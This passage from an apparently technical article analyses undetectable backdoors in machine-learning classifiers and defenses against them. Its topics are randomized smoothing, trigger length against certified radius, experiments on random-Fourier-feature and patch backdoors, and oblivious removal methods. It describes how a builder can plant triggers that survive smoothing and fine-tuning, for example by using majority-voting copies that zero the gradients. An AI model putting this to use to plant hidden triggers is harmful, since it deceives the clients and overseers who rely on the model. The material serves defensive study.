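When η = 2, raising σ from 1 to 4 leaves the trigger working and pushes the votes on clean inputs towards a tie. The smoothed model can't become confident within the trigger's reach, because it would have to be equally confident in both classes.

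The limit also helps the defender. If a single clean input has a certified radius of 1.5, no trigger of this kind can be shorter than 3.0, whereas the ordinary certificate for that input rules out triggers only up to 1.5. The stronger bound holds only for a shift that reverses every prediction, and a builder can plant other kinds of trigger.

### No scale is usable for this network

Random Fourier features are very sensitive to noise. Averaging a cosine feature over noise of scale σ multiplies it by about exp(−2π²σ²d), because gᵢ has a squared length of about d. When the noise has length σ√d = 0.16, the features keep 60% of their size. At a length of 0.5 they keep 0.7%, and at 1.0 practically nothing, so the votes on clean inputs approach a tie.

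The trigger's length is 2d^(1/(2c)), where c is a whole number that the builder chooses, so it is always longer than 2. It changes about d^(1/c) coordinates. Noise with a total length of even 0.5 wipes out the features, so a defender who increases σ ruins the classifier long before σ approaches the trigger's length.

The next table compares the trigger with the protected radius from the worked example, again with ε = 0.1. "Tighter" means the radius calculated with the constant 0.80.

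| Input | σ | Protected radius | Protected radius, tighter | Trigger, c = 2 | Trigger, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet (d = 150,528) | 1.97 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 39.4 | 14.6 |

For c = 2, the trigger and the protected radius both grow as d^(1/4), so the trigger stays about 300 times as long as the radius at every image size, or 64 times with the tighter constant. For c = 3, the trigger grows more slowly than the protected radius, but the radius would overtake it only when inputs have about 10³⁰ dimensions, or more than 10²¹ with the tighter constant.

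A larger c makes the trigger shorter but also confines the secret to fewer coordinates. For c = 3, the secret occupies about 15 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. The proof of undetectability is asymptotic in the dimension, so it doesn't show that finding a secret this small is infeasible.

A defender who rejects impossible pixel values would also catch the trigger. It changes few coordinates, but each by about 2 on average, which is twice the full range of pixel values from 0 to 1. Stretching the pixel range before the images enter the network could make the change fit. But two inputs half a unit apart already have practically unrelated features, so a wider range makes it harder for the network to learn anything from images.

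### What experiments have tested

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). Their main test used 64-dimensional inputs, 1,200 features and a secret spread over 10 coordinates, which gives a trigger of length 6.3. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of inputs correctly, and a clean one classified 68.4% correctly. Adding the secret vector changed the predicted class of 86.9% of inputs, compared with 48.9% for a random vector of the wrong key.

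The shortfall from 100% came from their parameters, which allowed gᵢ·v to be too far from a half-integer. With a stricter setting, the trigger changed the class of at least 99.8% of inputs. Six statistical tests showed no significant difference between the weights or outputs of backdoored and clean networks. Collins and colleagues caution that their inputs had at most 128 dimensions, which may be too few for the cryptographic argument to be meaningful.

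They leave tests of smoothing for later work. The formula for the averaged cosine suggests that, with 64 dimensions, σ = 0.02 would leave the features at 60% of their size and σ = 0.05 would leave them at 4%. At the usual scales of 0.25 and above, clean accuracy should fall to chance. At σ = 0.02, the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 noisy copies is 0.08, about an eightieth of the trigger's length.

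Most backdoor experiments use a cruder method. The attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and gives them the wrong label, so the network learns to return that label whenever the pattern appears. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) planted patterns in the corner of images from CIFAR-10 and from Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They made 250 copies of each test image with Gaussian noise added and measured how widely the network's answers varied.

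Noise rarely changed the prediction on images with a working trigger, and predictions varied less than on clean images, particularly at small σ. The more reliably a trigger worked, the less the predictions varied (a correlation of −0.77 between success and variation on CIFAR-10). A vote over noisy copies would therefore usually return the attacker's class, with a larger certified radius than a clean image gets. Grosse and colleagues did not issue certificates or train the networks on noise, and they stopped the CIFAR-10 training early, at about 60% accuracy, so their results don't settle how a properly trained smoothed classifier would behave.

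An unusually steady answer could reveal a trigger. In tests, this steadiness separated batches of images with working triggers from other batches almost perfectly. However, patterns that a search program constructed after training made even clean networks give steady answers, so a steady answer doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. The test would also miss the random-feature backdoor, because its triggered inputs have the same vote shares as clean ones.

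### Controlling the training

With the random-feature backdoor, the builder runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draws. A client could therefore remove the backdoor by supplying the random numbers itself and having the builder prove that it used them. Producing such a proof currently takes the builder much more work than the training itself. As Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge, these proofs also don't help a client who relies on the builder to design the training method.

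Training the delivered model a little further may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a builder can replace any network with three identical copies that decide the answer by majority vote. A small change to any single weight then doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

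Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* why querying a model near the input is risky when its builder is malicious. A builder who wants one person's tax return to pass can assign the wrong answer throughout the region where noisy copies of that return fall. Hardly any other return lies in this region, so the model's measured accuracy stays the same. The smoothed model then gives a confident wrong answer without needing a trigger.

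Their alternative queries the model at points spread over the whole range of inputs and uses known structure in the true answers to work out the answer at the input of interest. An older idea from computer science shows how this can work. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on a scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we choose a random number u, query the program for x + u and y − u, and then query it for the sum of the two results. Each of the three queries is random, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority gives the correct sum, even if no one knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

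Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to several kinds of true answers.

Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function and inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. For an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. The model is usually accurate at such points. The defender fits a straight line to the model's answers at the two points, reads off the value at x*, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the dimension d, and the method needs no labelled data, whereas training a new linear model needs at least on the order of d labelled examples.

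The guarantee covers every x*, including one the builder chose, but the method amplifies the model's errors. In high dimensions, both random points usually lie close together near the far end of the line, so a small error in either answer becomes a large one at x*. For the method's answer to be within δ of the correct one, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20d) on most inputs, where d is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.0000016. The builder can still shift the answer by any amount up to δ.

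If the noise in the true labels is harmless and independent, an improved version reduces the growth in error from a multiple of d to about d^(1/10), which is 2.2 for 3,072 dimensions, ignoring constants. The expected answer then equals the linear function's value, so the builder can't systematically push it up or down.

A similar method handles polynomial answers, but errors can grow by a factor of about (dk²)^k for degree k in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 150 million for a quadratic in 3,072 dimensions.

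For inputs made of independent random bits, any function is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose the true function is close to one whose nonzero weights are all large, such as a shallow decision tree or a function of only a few bits. Any accurate model must then contain the same large weights, because removing one would noticeably increase its error. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. The resulting model is practically independent of anything else the builder did. For functions that combine about log d bits at a time, this method is faster than training from scratch.

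All three methods rely on a description of the true labelling function instead of on the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled inputs, but often has to assume that the true function has the required form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give no general account of which functions are suitable, and they show that secure removal can't work for every distribution of data. Whether a photograph shows a cat is not close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of its pixels, and photographs are not spread uniformly over a convex region. These methods therefore can't yet replace smoothing for the image classifiers on which researchers usually test it.
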